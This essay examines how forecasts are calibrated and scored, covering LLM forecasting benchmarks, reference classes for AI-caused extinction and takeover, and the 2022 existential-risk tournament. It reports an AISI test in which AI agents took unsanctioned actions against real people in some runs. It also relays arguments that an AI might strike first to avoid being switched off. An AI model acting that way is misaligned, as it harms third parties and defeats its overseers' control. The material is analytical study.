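A forecaster in a tournament may give probabilities for an election in Nepal, a ceasefire and an oil price. These events do not belong to any natural reference class, but checking her calibration does not require one. An assessor takes all the events to which she gave a 70% probability and checks whether about 70% of them happened. Events that happen only once can therefore be tested together, even if they have nothing in common except the probability she gave them.

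Van Fraassen rejected this crude method because errors on different questions can cancel out. Suppose a quiz player gives each of her 80 answers an 80% chance of being right. She gets 26 of the 40 hard questions right (65%) and 38 of the 40 easy ones (95%). Her total is 64 out of 80 (80%), so she is perfectly calibrated overall, even though she was overconfident by 15 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 15 points on the easy ones.

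Pooling therefore makes a record easy to check but harder to apply to a new question. If a forecaster's past forecasts of 5% came true one time in twenty, this supports her next forecast of 5% only if we assume that her skill carries over. That assumption is reasonable if the new question resembles those in her record, but less secure if the event is decades away, concerns another subject or is much less likely than those she usually forecasts.

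### Five, ten and twenty-five years ahead

Old long-range forecasts are difficult to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that many were too imprecise to count as true or false, and that the data needed to check others might no longer exist. Tetlock had avoided the first problem by asking precise questions in 1988 and 1997, some about events 25 years ahead, and by 2022 he could score the forecasts.

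Thirteen people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997. In both years they judged which of 21 countries or groups would officially declare that they had nuclear weapons and back the declaration with a test explosion. In 1997 they also judged whether secession, war or negotiation would change borders in 40 cases. The table gives their Brier scores, along with the score someone would get by giving the overall frequency as the probability for every case.

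| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons:** share of cases that changed | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Overall frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| **Borders:** share of cases that changed | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Overall frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

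Scores get worse with time in both subjects, partly because more of the events happen, which makes them harder to forecast. Comparing the forecasters' error with the error from giving every case the same probability, the overall frequency, allows for this. The nuclear specialists' error was about a third of that baseline at ten years and half of it at 25. On borders, the forecasters' error rose from about two thirds of the baseline to nearly nine tenths over the same period. The baseline is demanding, since nobody in 1997 knew how many borders would change.

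Almost everyone was well calibrated. Averaged over the three horizons, the calibration error was 0.002 for the nuclear specialists, 0.003 for the other forecasters on the same questions, and 0.002 for both groups on the border questions. The nuclear specialists did better because of their higher resolution (0.046 compared with 0.023). They gave an average probability of 72% for countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% for those that did not. The non-specialists gave 52% and 13%.

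The specialists' advantage rests on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their status, and Tetlock and colleagues count five changes because two of these countries appeared in both rounds. They also say they chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance, and that the period was calm. The study seems to refute the claim that forecasting 25 years ahead is impossible, but it is weak evidence about how well people generally forecast that far ahead.

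On average, the forecasters' probabilities were about two percentage points too high for nuclear weapons and about two points too low for borders, so the two biases would nearly cancel if the records were pooled.

Forecasters also had trouble extending a risk over time. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance in the next five years, and thinks the risk is constant, should give it a 19% chance over ten years and 41% over 25. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their estimates by less than this. The nuclear specialists came closest to the correct figures.

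### Does skill in one subject carry over to another?

Expertise did not help equally in both subjects. People who had published on secession and border disputes forecast them no better than people who had not, so a specialist's credentials are a poor substitute for a forecasting record. This doesn't settle whether the same individuals did well on both sets of questions, which is closer to what the assumption requires. The Good Judgment tournaments are more encouraging on that point, because the superforecasters earned their scores on a wide mix of political and economic questions, though nearly all of those questions were about events only months away.

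In 1997 Tetlock also asked about the use of nuclear weapons in combat. The nuclear specialists gave it an average probability of 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, compared with 13% and 18% from the others. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. But the lower forecast always scores better when an event doesn't happen, so this one case doesn't show that their skill at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons carried over to forecasting their use. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that an attack before 2007 would have reversed the order, with average Brier scores of 0.85 for the specialists and 0.73 for the others.

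They add that nobody can know whether the annual risk in those years was 5% and the world was lucky, or whether the risk was a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of getting through 25 years without an attack would be about 28%, which is not very unlikely. For the next century, the specialists and non-specialists gave almost the same figures, 40% and 42%, so trusting the specialists more would barely change a reader's estimate.

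### Below 5%

The long-range study provides almost no evidence about small probabilities. The forecasters could answer only in steps of 0.1 and were told to round down to zero if the probability seemed closer to zero than to 0.1. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero, and a person who thought the chance was 4% gave the same answer as one who thought it was one in a million. The calibration error of 0.002 is also little help, because it is a squared gap. It corresponds to a typical gap of about 4.5 percentage points, which is nearly as large as a forecast of 5%.

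A finer scale solves only part of the problem, because rare events provide few outcomes to count. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 unrelated events and none happens. This result had a 37% chance if the real probability of each event was 1%, and a 90% chance if it was 0.1%. A statistician would normally reject the 1% only after about 300 such forecasts without a single event. Few people make 300 forecasts at that level, and those who do have probably not made them all about comparable matters.

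The Brier score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 5% scores 0.9025 and one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.998, although the second thought it fifty times less likely. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophes. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is 3.0 for the first forecaster and 6.9 for the second. This gives forecasters a stronger reason to take care with small numbers, but it can't show which forecaster was right until the event happens.

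### AI forecasters in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have also tested the calibration of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM can answer thousands of questions, so it can build up a record much faster than a person can.

Early LLM forecasts were poor. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Schoenegger and Park that a single LLM forecast at close to chance level if it could not look anything up. Results were still poor two years later, when *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. All of the questions resolved after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, slightly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. According to *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*,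 the models in the Kalshi test were systematically overconfident, and most did worse than the base rate would have done. The 2025 paper says superforecasters were much better calibrated, but it cites a 2015 book for that comparison, so the humans had answered different questions.

Companies were already building systems that let LLMs search the news, produce several forecasts and combine them. *ForecastBench*, a continuing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares such systems with superforecasters. On three sets of questions, the superforecasters' median forecasts had Brier scores between 0.074 and 0.115, and the best earlier LLM systems had scores between 0.107 and 0.145. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) introduced a new system and claimed that it was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, but also called the benchmark relatively easy.

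The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had reached that level by July 2026. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from forecasting platforms and markets, which no system had done before. However, the institute had last polled superforecasters in 2024 and used statistical extrapolation to compare them with systems answering newer questions. It planned to poll them again in the autumn.

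Humans and machines answer the same questions at the same time on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on 99 questions. On its scale, zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the humans did better. The AI team scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. A year earlier, the AI team had scored −20.03. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer round, a gap far too small to show that either team was better.

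The best individual humans were still slightly ahead. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system, and in summer four of them did.

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest open to anyone. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that an AI system from the company Preseen came third in the spring of 2026, behind two humans, on about fifty questions. The Hindustan Times reported that on 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Cup for the first time and others came second and fifth. A win on so few questions depends a good deal on luck. The Cup also rewards early forecasting, which favours a program that can forecast at any hour. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that results like these are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.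 The team comparisons are better evidence, and they suggest that AI systems and human forecasters are roughly equal.

Most of these results are overall scores, which combine calibration with resolution. The July and spring reports give no separate figures for calibration, so it is unclear how much of the overconfidence found in 2025 remains in the newer systems. De Neufville writes that they are still sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

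AI systems' forecasting skill does not seem to carry over equally to every type of question. They matched superforecasters in May 2026 on *ForecastBench* questions generated from data series, where looking up base rates helps, and only later on questions about one-off events. Conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, have been harder. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts interviewed for the piece thought the best systems were probably still behind superforecasters on conditional questions.

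Long-range forecasts are even harder to test. The questions in the spring tournament all resolved within about five months, and no current system has existed for ten years. Developers can have a system forecast from a past date using only the news available then, which could in principle produce a 25-year record in an afternoon. But if an LLM was trained on later text, that text may include the outcomes.

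## Reference classes proposed for AI catastrophe, 2007 to 2026

A forecaster with no track record on a subject can still start from a base rate. Tetlock and Gardner observed that the best forecasters usually do this, then adjust for whatever is unusual about the case. Anyone who tries this for human extinction from AI must first choose which base rate to use. Frequentists have struggled with that choice since Venn, and many philosophers assumed that only frequentists faced it.

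### A problem for every theory of probability

A non-smoking philosophy professor's chance of living to 80 depends on the class in which we count him, so a theory that identifies probability with frequency needs a way to choose the class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the other theories of probability have the same problem. If a probability is a physical tendency, the professor may have one tendency to reach 80 as a non-smoker and another as a non-smoker who rides a motorcycle. If a probability is the support that evidence gives to a conclusion, it depends on which evidence we include.

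Hájek accepts that subjectivists can avoid the problem by treating the professor's probability as just somebody's credence. But he objects that if a theory permits any coherent credence, it is unclear why anyone should let credences guide their decisions. A subjectivist can add a rule that credences should follow known frequencies, but then she has to say which frequencies. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) likewise argues that calling probabilities credences doesn't solve the problem, because the hard part is working out which facts should constrain them.

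Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. The professor has one probability of reaching 80 given that he is male and another given that he doesn't smoke, and there is no further fact about which is his real probability. Hájek concedes that this doesn't tell the professor which number to use when he buys a pension. The researcher who gives extinction a 5% probability has the same problem, because different descriptions of AI suggest different probabilities and she can act on only one.

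### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. In the earlier example, it snowed on 12 of 100 days, and 10 of those 12 were among the 40 overcast days. A forecaster who uses the class of all days says 0.12 every day and has a Brier score of 0.106. If she uses the narrower classes, she says 0.25 on overcast days and about 0.03 on the others, and her score improves to 0.094.

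Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, considers people who must give the same credence to any two cases they can't tell apart. He proves that they do best, under every proper scoring rule, if they use the frequencies in the narrowest classes they can distinguish. As with Ramsey's toadstools, this is because a single number for a whole class scores best when it equals the frequency in that class.

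The proof assumes that the forecaster knows the frequency in each narrow class. But the narrowest class for the first AI system more capable than people has no past members to count, so a forecaster has to use a wider one. She could count new inventions, arrivals of a more capable species, or dangers that people have said might end humanity. None of these classes contains another, so she can't use the advice to take the narrowest class to choose between them.

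Thorn also has a method for narrow classes whose frequency is unknown. Most large subsets of a large class have roughly the same frequency as the whole class, so a person who knows nothing else about a subset can expect it to have that frequency too. This helps if she knows how often it snows but has lost her records of which days were overcast. It doesn't help much with AI, because AI belongs to several wide classes with very different frequencies, and people know a good deal about how it differs from the other members of those classes.

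*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone making thousands of predictions, but can't solve it for an individual case. Extinction is an individual case, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say it has no suitable reference class.

### Past cases or causes

A couple planning a new kitchen can estimate how long it will take by adding up the time each job should take, which psychologists call the inside view, or by asking how long their neighbours' kitchens took, which psychologists call the outside view. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo wrote in 1993 that the outside view is much more likely to be realistic if people apply both methods with equal skill.

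In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether the outside view works for advanced AI. Hanson compared AI with the arrival of farming and industry, each of which made the economy grow many times faster than before. Yudkowsky thought that past cases are a good guide only when the same causes are at work. He considered a machine that could improve its own intelligence a new kind of cause, so he preferred to reason about what it would do. He accepted that this would give rough predictions without precise numbers.

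Hanson's reference class has two members, which is very few for estimating a frequency. Yudkowsky's method avoids this problem but gives outsiders no record of similar predictions to check.

Yudkowsky later complained that people were using the phrase "outside view" to end conversations. If someone objects that a comparison ignores an important difference, people can easily reply that the outside view always feels wrong but is usually right. A related complaint is that the method turns into "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. For example, one side may point out that people have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong, while the other replies that less intelligent species have often fared badly when humans arrived.

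In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI developments, asked people to stop using the term "outside view". It had come to cover extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and distrusting strange conclusions, among other habits. Philip Tetlock's research supports starting from a base rate, but Kokotajlo objected that people were using the prestige of that research to support methods it had not tested. He advised them to name the actual method instead. This seems right, and it would also help with reference class tennis, because someone who has to name a class can be asked why she chose it.

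Zach Freitas-Groff, whose *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) collects reference classes for AI risk, defends the method against both complaints. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) He thinks a reference class should start a discussion rather than settle it. People who disagree about the classes can still see which ones they would have to rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

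He suggests adjusting the starting figure according to how strongly other arguments favour one outcome. Suppose a person starts from a 4% chance of extinction, or odds of 1 to 24. She then hears an argument about the goals of AI systems, and judges that she would be three times as likely to find it convincing in a world where extinction is coming as in one where it is not. Her odds become 3 to 24, or about 11%. If she had started from 0.03%, the same argument would have raised her estimate only to 0.09%, so her choice of reference class affects the result more than the argument does.

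### When the count is zero

Humans have never gone extinct, so the frequency of human extinction is zero in every class of past events. This does not mean that the probability is zero, just as surviving ten games of Russian roulette does not mean that the gun is harmless.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a rule for such cases. If something has happened in k out of n trials, the probability that it happens in the next one is

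(k + 1)/(n + 2).

The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance p of producing the event, and that before the first trial all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. When k is zero, all n trials have passed without the event. The chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which averages 1/(n + 1) over all values of p. For n + 1 trials, the average is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second average by the first gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next trial also passes without the event, so the probability that the event occurs is 1/(n + 2).

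Suppose we count ten technologies that transformed the world, such as farming, printing and electricity. None of them caused human extinction, so Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a probability of 1/12, or about 8%, of doing so. If we instead count 10,000 inventions of every kind, the rule gives 1/10,002, or about 0.01%. Advanced AI would belong to both classes, and the history is the same in each case, so the two estimates differ only because of the class we chose.

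Thorn's reason for preferring narrower classes doesn't apply here, because the observed frequency is zero in both classes. Reichenbach's advice still seems to favour 1/12, since the transforming technologies are the narrower class, but the gap between 1/12 and 1/10,002 comes entirely from the prior in Laplace's rule. Before any of these technologies had appeared, the rule would have given a probability of 1/2 that the first would cause extinction, and only a 1 in 11 chance that humanity would survive all ten. Few people would have accepted those figures in advance, and someone who rejects them has no reason to accept 1/12.

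Tom Davidson tried to improve on this starting assumption in his estimate of when AGI might arrive, whether or not it causes a catastrophe. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, and he dates the start of the field to a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth. He imagines someone isolated since then who learns each year only how much effort went into AI research and that nobody has built AGI yet.

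Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that the basic model counts each calendar year as one trial, with a constant but unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule would have given AGI a probability of 1/2 in the first year and 10/11 within the first ten, which is far too high for such an ambitious goal. Davidson therefore replaced the 1/2 with a much smaller number, based on how often other ambitious research efforts succeed.

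If the chance in the first year was 1 in 300, and each failure adds one to the second number, as in Laplace's rule, the chance after 64 years of failure is 1 in 364. The chance of success in the following 16 years is then 16/379, or about 4%. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Davidson also tried counting researchers' working years or computing power as the trials. Both have grown quickly, which makes early success more likely in those versions. His central estimate was about 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18% for other plausible choices. For 2100, it was 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%.

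Epoch AI's explanation also appeared on the forum LessWrong, as *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. A commenter there rejected the idea of a "first trial", arguing that the result is useless because AI research had no clear beginning at which a probability of success could apply. That goes too far, because Davidson shows what follows from a range of starting assumptions, and a person who thinks the chance by 2036 is 60% can see that she must be relying on something other than the years of failure. But the commenter did find the step that depends most on judgment. Even after 64 failures, the starting value of 1 in 300 affects the answer far more than the failures do.

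### Freitas-Groff's six classes

Davidson's classes concern how hard AGI is to build. Freitas-Groff collected six classes for what might happen afterwards and considered two outcomes, human extinction and what he calls takeover, which is the share of the resources now available to humans that AI would control. For five of the classes, he could estimate the chance of extinction within fifty years, or of a proxy for extinction such as a serious product defect.

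| Class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that might have seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Serious defects in products | almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known threats of human extinction | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

The sixth class is governments and corporations, which he treats as more intelligent than any individual person. He gives no figure for extinction in this class, but he estimates that governments and corporations control about 20% of resources.

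For the class of capable species, the frequency depends heavily on which species count as intelligent. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans reached their part of the world, so the frequency is 50% if only humans count. Freitas-Groff notes that, as far as he knows, the other seven species of great ape have caused no extinctions. The average is therefore about 6% across all eight great apes, and 0.1% across some 450 species of primate.

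Each of these classes is defensible. Joe Carlsmith, who has written about the risk from power-seeking AI, points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice never depended on chimpanzees. This suggests that greater intelligence doesn't usually lead to the extinction of other species, which is a reason to include the other apes. But if AI would exceed humans by as much as humans exceed other apes, humans are the relevant precedent and the other apes should be left out. We can't choose between these classes without an opinion about what advanced AI would be like, which is what we hoped the class would help us work out.

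The extinctions also took tens of thousands of years, so Freitas-Groff had to convert them into a risk over fifty years. If AI changes the world no faster than a new species does, almost none of the risk falls within fifty years. If the pace of change depends on how much computation AI performs, all of the risk might. He weighted the two possibilities equally. In his data, humans wiped out 62% to 80% of large animals in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. He sees a parallel with the fear that AI might improve too quickly for people to adapt.

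For past inventions, he went through a list and picked out those for which he could imagine a story that ended in something like extinction. He didn't use Laplace's rule. He started from a different assumption, called the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to chances close to 0 or 1. After n inventions and no extinctions, it makes the probability for the next one

1/(2n + 2).

He found about ten categories of threatening invention, which gives a probability of 1/22, or 4.5%, over ten years. (Laplace's rule would give 1/12.) When he counted the same inventions individually, he had about ninety, and the probability fell by a factor of eight, to 0.5%.

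He also worked out how high the risk could be without making humanity's survival very surprising. If each of ten categories had a chance r of causing extinction, the chance of surviving them all would be (1 − r)¹⁰, which falls to 1% when r is 37%. Survival so far would have been unlikely but not extraordinary even at that level of risk, so a class of ten can rule out only very high risks.

Estimates for known threats, which include asteroids, exploding stars, climate change, nuclear war and attacks with biological weapons, are far lower. They come from models of how often such events occur and how many people they might kill, since there have been no human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency. Freitas-Groff expects these estimates to be too low as a guide to AI, because it is hard to kill everyone by accident and easier for something that is trying to. But he included only threats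 that scientists have examined carefully, and a less well-established threat might deserve a lower figure.

### Combining the classes

Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the class of capable species, less to the known threats, and much less to the others. He then averaged the classes' probabilities using both an arithmetic mean, which adds up the weighted probabilities, and a geometric mean of odds, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root. A very small probability greatly lowers the geometric mean.

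Suppose two equally weighted classes give probabilities of 5% and 0.005%. Their arithmetic mean is 2.5%. The corresponding odds are about 0.053 and 0.00005, and their geometric mean is 0.0016, which is a probability of 0.16%. The arithmetic mean is natural for someone who thinks one of the classes is right but doesn't know which. The geometric mean suits someone who regards both as rough measurements of the same quantity, and it treats being wrong by a factor of ten as equally serious in either direction.

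The arithmetic mean of all his classes gives a probability of about 4% for extinction within fifty years, more than a hundred times the geometric mean of about 0.03%. Allowing for other ways to interpret and combine the classes, he puts the probability of human extinction from AGI by 2070 between 1/10,000 and 1/6.

Freitas-Groff's range for AI control of current human resources is 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% and 26%. These figures are higher largely because the things he counted have happened. Humans use about half of the world's land, corporations own more than half of its assets, and several inventions have transformed the economy. But AI could control a large share of resources without causing a catastrophe, since people might still decide what the AI does and might benefit from it. Freitas-Groff says only that the combined risk of extinction and permanent loss of human control should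 lie between his two ranges.

He describes the work as rough, and some of the figures need correcting. He reports estimates between 34% and 69% for the share of the economy that AI might run within fifty years, with a weighted average of 30.5%. An average can't be lower than all of its inputs, so either the weights or the arithmetic is wrong.

The researcher's 5% for extinction is within the first range, so a critic can't dismiss it as a fantasy without precedent. But the range doesn't show that 5% is a better estimate than 0.1% or 15%, which are also within it. Her colleague's 99% is far outside the range. In Freitas-Groff's view, the only reference class that supports an extinction probability of around a half or more is what humans have done to large animals. A person with a very high estimate must either rely on that comparison or have a strong argument from causes.

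### Survivors count only survivals

Even a complete list of dangerous inventions would be a flawed source of frequencies. Nobody can record the extinction of their own species, so the list would include no human extinctions, however great the danger was.

If civilizations on 1,000 planets each develop ten dangerous technologies, and each technology has a 20% chance of destroying the civilization that develops it, about 107 civilizations will survive all ten. Historians in each surviving civilization will count no extinctions in ten trials, so Laplace's rule will give them a probability of 1/12, or about 8%, that the next technology destroys them, when the real chance is 20%. If the real chance were 1%, about 904 civilizations would survive, and their historians would also count no extinctions and calculate 1/12.

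Some philosophers think the historians should take their survival as evidence of safety, because survival was much more likely if the technologies were safe. Others think it shouldn't change the historians' minds, because they could not have observed anything else. On either view, the historians are wrong to treat their record as a fair sample of what happens to civilizations.

Freitas-Groff thinks this bias mainly affects natural dangers, such as asteroids, because observers can evolve only after a long period without such disasters. Nuclear and biological weapons are so recent that selection has had little time to operate. The bias also disappears for catastrophes that leave witnesses. If people permanently lost control to AI but survived, someone could record it.

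The same bias affects the scoring of forecasts. Anyone alive in 2070 to check the researcher's 5% forecast of extinction by that date will find that extinction did not happen. A forecaster who said 0% will therefore have a better Brier score, even if the real chance was 50%.

### Counting incidents

Since nobody can count AI catastrophes, one might count smaller events that could lead to them. Freitas-Groff tried this with a public database of accidents and other harms involving AI, which goes back to 1982. He looked for "critical" incidents, which include cases where AI killed many people or seriously disrupted a country, as well as near misses.

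His results depended on what he counted as a trial. Critical incidents involved 0.03% of all AI companies and 11% of major ones. To estimate the chance of everyone on Earth dying, he had to fit a curve to the numbers of deaths and extend it to eight billion. Normal and lognormal curves, on which very large events are extremely rare, gave a chance of practically zero. A Pareto curve, on which they are less rare, gave up to about 1 in 10,000 a year. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit, and he considers this reference class uninformative about extinction. That seems fair, because the estimate depends almost entirely on the curve, and he had too few incidents to show which curve is right.

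In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) provided a count with a clearer denominator, from 122 runs of a cybersecurity test with seven AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs, or about 8%.

Even here, the frequency depends on the reference class. Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI had used in 43 runs, a rate of 21%. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35 runs, a rate of 3%. The other five models had no cases in 44 combined runs. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the ten cases carry less information than ten independent ones would.

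The test conditions also limit how far the count generalises. AISI gave the agents open access to the internet, switched off some of the developers' safety filters, and set up the task incorrectly in some runs. It says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The 8% is therefore a rate for this test, and a company that wanted to know how often its own agents would do something similar would have to count its own runs.

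A forecast of catastrophe needs a second number as well. For any one run,

chance of catastrophe = chance of an unsanctioned action × chance that such an action leads to catastrophe.

AISI's count is evidence about the first factor only. For the second, we have ten actions or groups of actions, and AISI found no real-world harm from any of them. Laplace's rule would give the next one a 1 in 12 chance of ending in catastrophe, but it gives the same chance after any ten trials in which the event didn't occur, whatever the event is. It would be wrong to rely on that figure, and just as wrong to conclude from ten harmless cases that the chance is negligible.

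Aviation regulators can estimate how often a near miss turns into a crash because they have records of thousands of near misses and many crashes. For AI, there are precursors on record but no catastrophes. More incidents of the same kind would make the estimated rate of precursors more precise, but would not show how often a precursor leads to catastrophe. An estimate of that has to come from a causal argument about what a more capable system would be trying to do and what would stop it.

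## Forecasts about AI that have been scored, 2022 to 2026

Nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction, but a researcher who gives it a 5% probability could have one on shorter-term questions about AI, such as how well the best system will do on a mathematics test in two years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected short-term and long-term forecasts from the same people, partly to find out whether those who did well on the short-term questions gave high or low probabilities to extinction.

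### The tournament of 2022

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up its AI forecasts with the institute. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and similar threats. Over four stages they made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. Each team also summarized its arguments in writing, and the institute offered prizes for good explanations.

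In the tournament, AI causes extinction if it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. It causes a catastrophe if more than 10% of humans die within five years because of it. If everyone survived but people permanently lost control to AI, that would count as neither. The table gives the median probabilities.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe:** superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
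| AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| **Extinction:** superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Forecasts varied a lot within each group. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter at 0.25% or less. Among superforecasters, the upper quartile was 1%, and the lower quartile was too small to see on the institute's graph. The researcher's 5% would be unremarkable for an AI expert but very high for a superforecaster. Both medians fall within the range Freitas-Groff got from his reference classes (1/10,000 to 1/6 by 2070), so his range is no help in choosing between them.

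Few of the numbers came from calculations. Participants who gave low probabilities argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places, and that it might look for resources in space instead. Those who gave higher probabilities argued that an AI might strike first to stop people from switching it off, or might cool the planet to suit its own needs, and that it might need to succeed only once. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is speculation that requires no special knowledge. That seems a fair description of the arguments about whether advanced AI would kill everyone, but it is less fair to the forecasts of how quickly AI would improve, which people can partly base on past trends.

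The organisers had hoped that discussion would bring the two groups closer to agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' forecasting skill, and reports that the two groups did not converge. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite payments for persuading others. In comments below the announcement, some participants blamed the tournament's format. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten the details of their own forecast.

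The experts were also an unusual sample. Commenters on the announcement point out that 51% of the experts dropped out and 42% had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 19% and 9% of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists worry about AI. The 3% is the median of 29 people who were willing to spend months debating human extinction, and AI researchers in general might give a different number.

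Another commenter pointed out that in the institute's survey of the public, people gave answers six orders of magnitude lower when they stated the risk of extinction as odds ("1 in how many?") instead of a percentage. A gap that large separates 5% from 1 in 20 million. An employee of the institute replied that the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, because they were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. This is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter for a median of 0.38%.

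### Paying people to predict each other

A prize for accuracy gives forecasters little reason to work hard on a question about 2100, because most of them will die before the prize can be awarded. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, write that feedback on the accuracy of extinction forecasts is slow and that few earlier outcomes are good substitutes for extinction. For questions about years after 2030, the tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers.

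*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method and illustrates it with a game. Anna, Bob and Charlie must each forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Since any shared answer wins, they might agree to skip the modelling. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they can win only by doing it too.

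A more general version of the argument supposes that each forecaster cares somewhat about the truth and somewhat about the prize. Let θ be the true value, f her forecast and m the average forecast of the others. She loses α(f − θ)² for being wrong and π(f − m)² for differing from the others, where α and π measure how much each matters to her. Her expected loss is smallest when

f = (α × her estimate of θ + π × her estimate of m)/(α + π).

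If everyone's evidence is unbiased and she has no other information about the truth, her own evidence gives her best estimate of θ. This is also her best estimate of m, because the others' evidence centres on the same true value. So she reports what she thinks, and a bigger prize gives her a reason to look for better evidence.

The assumption of unbiased evidence is essential. If the true chance of an event is 0.5%, but all the arguments in circulation make it look like 3%, everyone reports 3% and gets an excellent score, because the score can only penalize a forecaster for a mistake that others avoid.

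Karger and colleagues discuss several other ways the method could fail. For example, a forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language has a reason to ignore it, since the people whose forecasts she is trying to predict probably haven't seen it. They recommend large teams that share information freely. If the other team has fifty people, and each has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

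### Two tests of the method

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tried reciprocal scoring on ten questions that would soon have answers, about things like Covid-19 cases, the weather and the price of oil at the end of the month. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. People in one group could win $100 by being accurate, people in another by coming close to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and people in the control group only by luck.

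| | Median error (standardized, lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Reward for accuracy | −0.53 |
| Reward for matching the panel | −0.52 |
| Reward by luck | −0.34 |
| The superforecasters | −0.87 |

People who tried to match the panel's forecasts were therefore about as accurate as people who tried to predict the outcomes, though they did slightly worse on a measure that used their whole range of estimates instead of just the middle one. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy on outcomes that arrived within weeks, so their forecasts were closely connected to the facts. For extinction by 2100, people had to predict others' forecasts that couldn't be checked against an outcome for decades, so the experiment's success doesn't automatically carry over.

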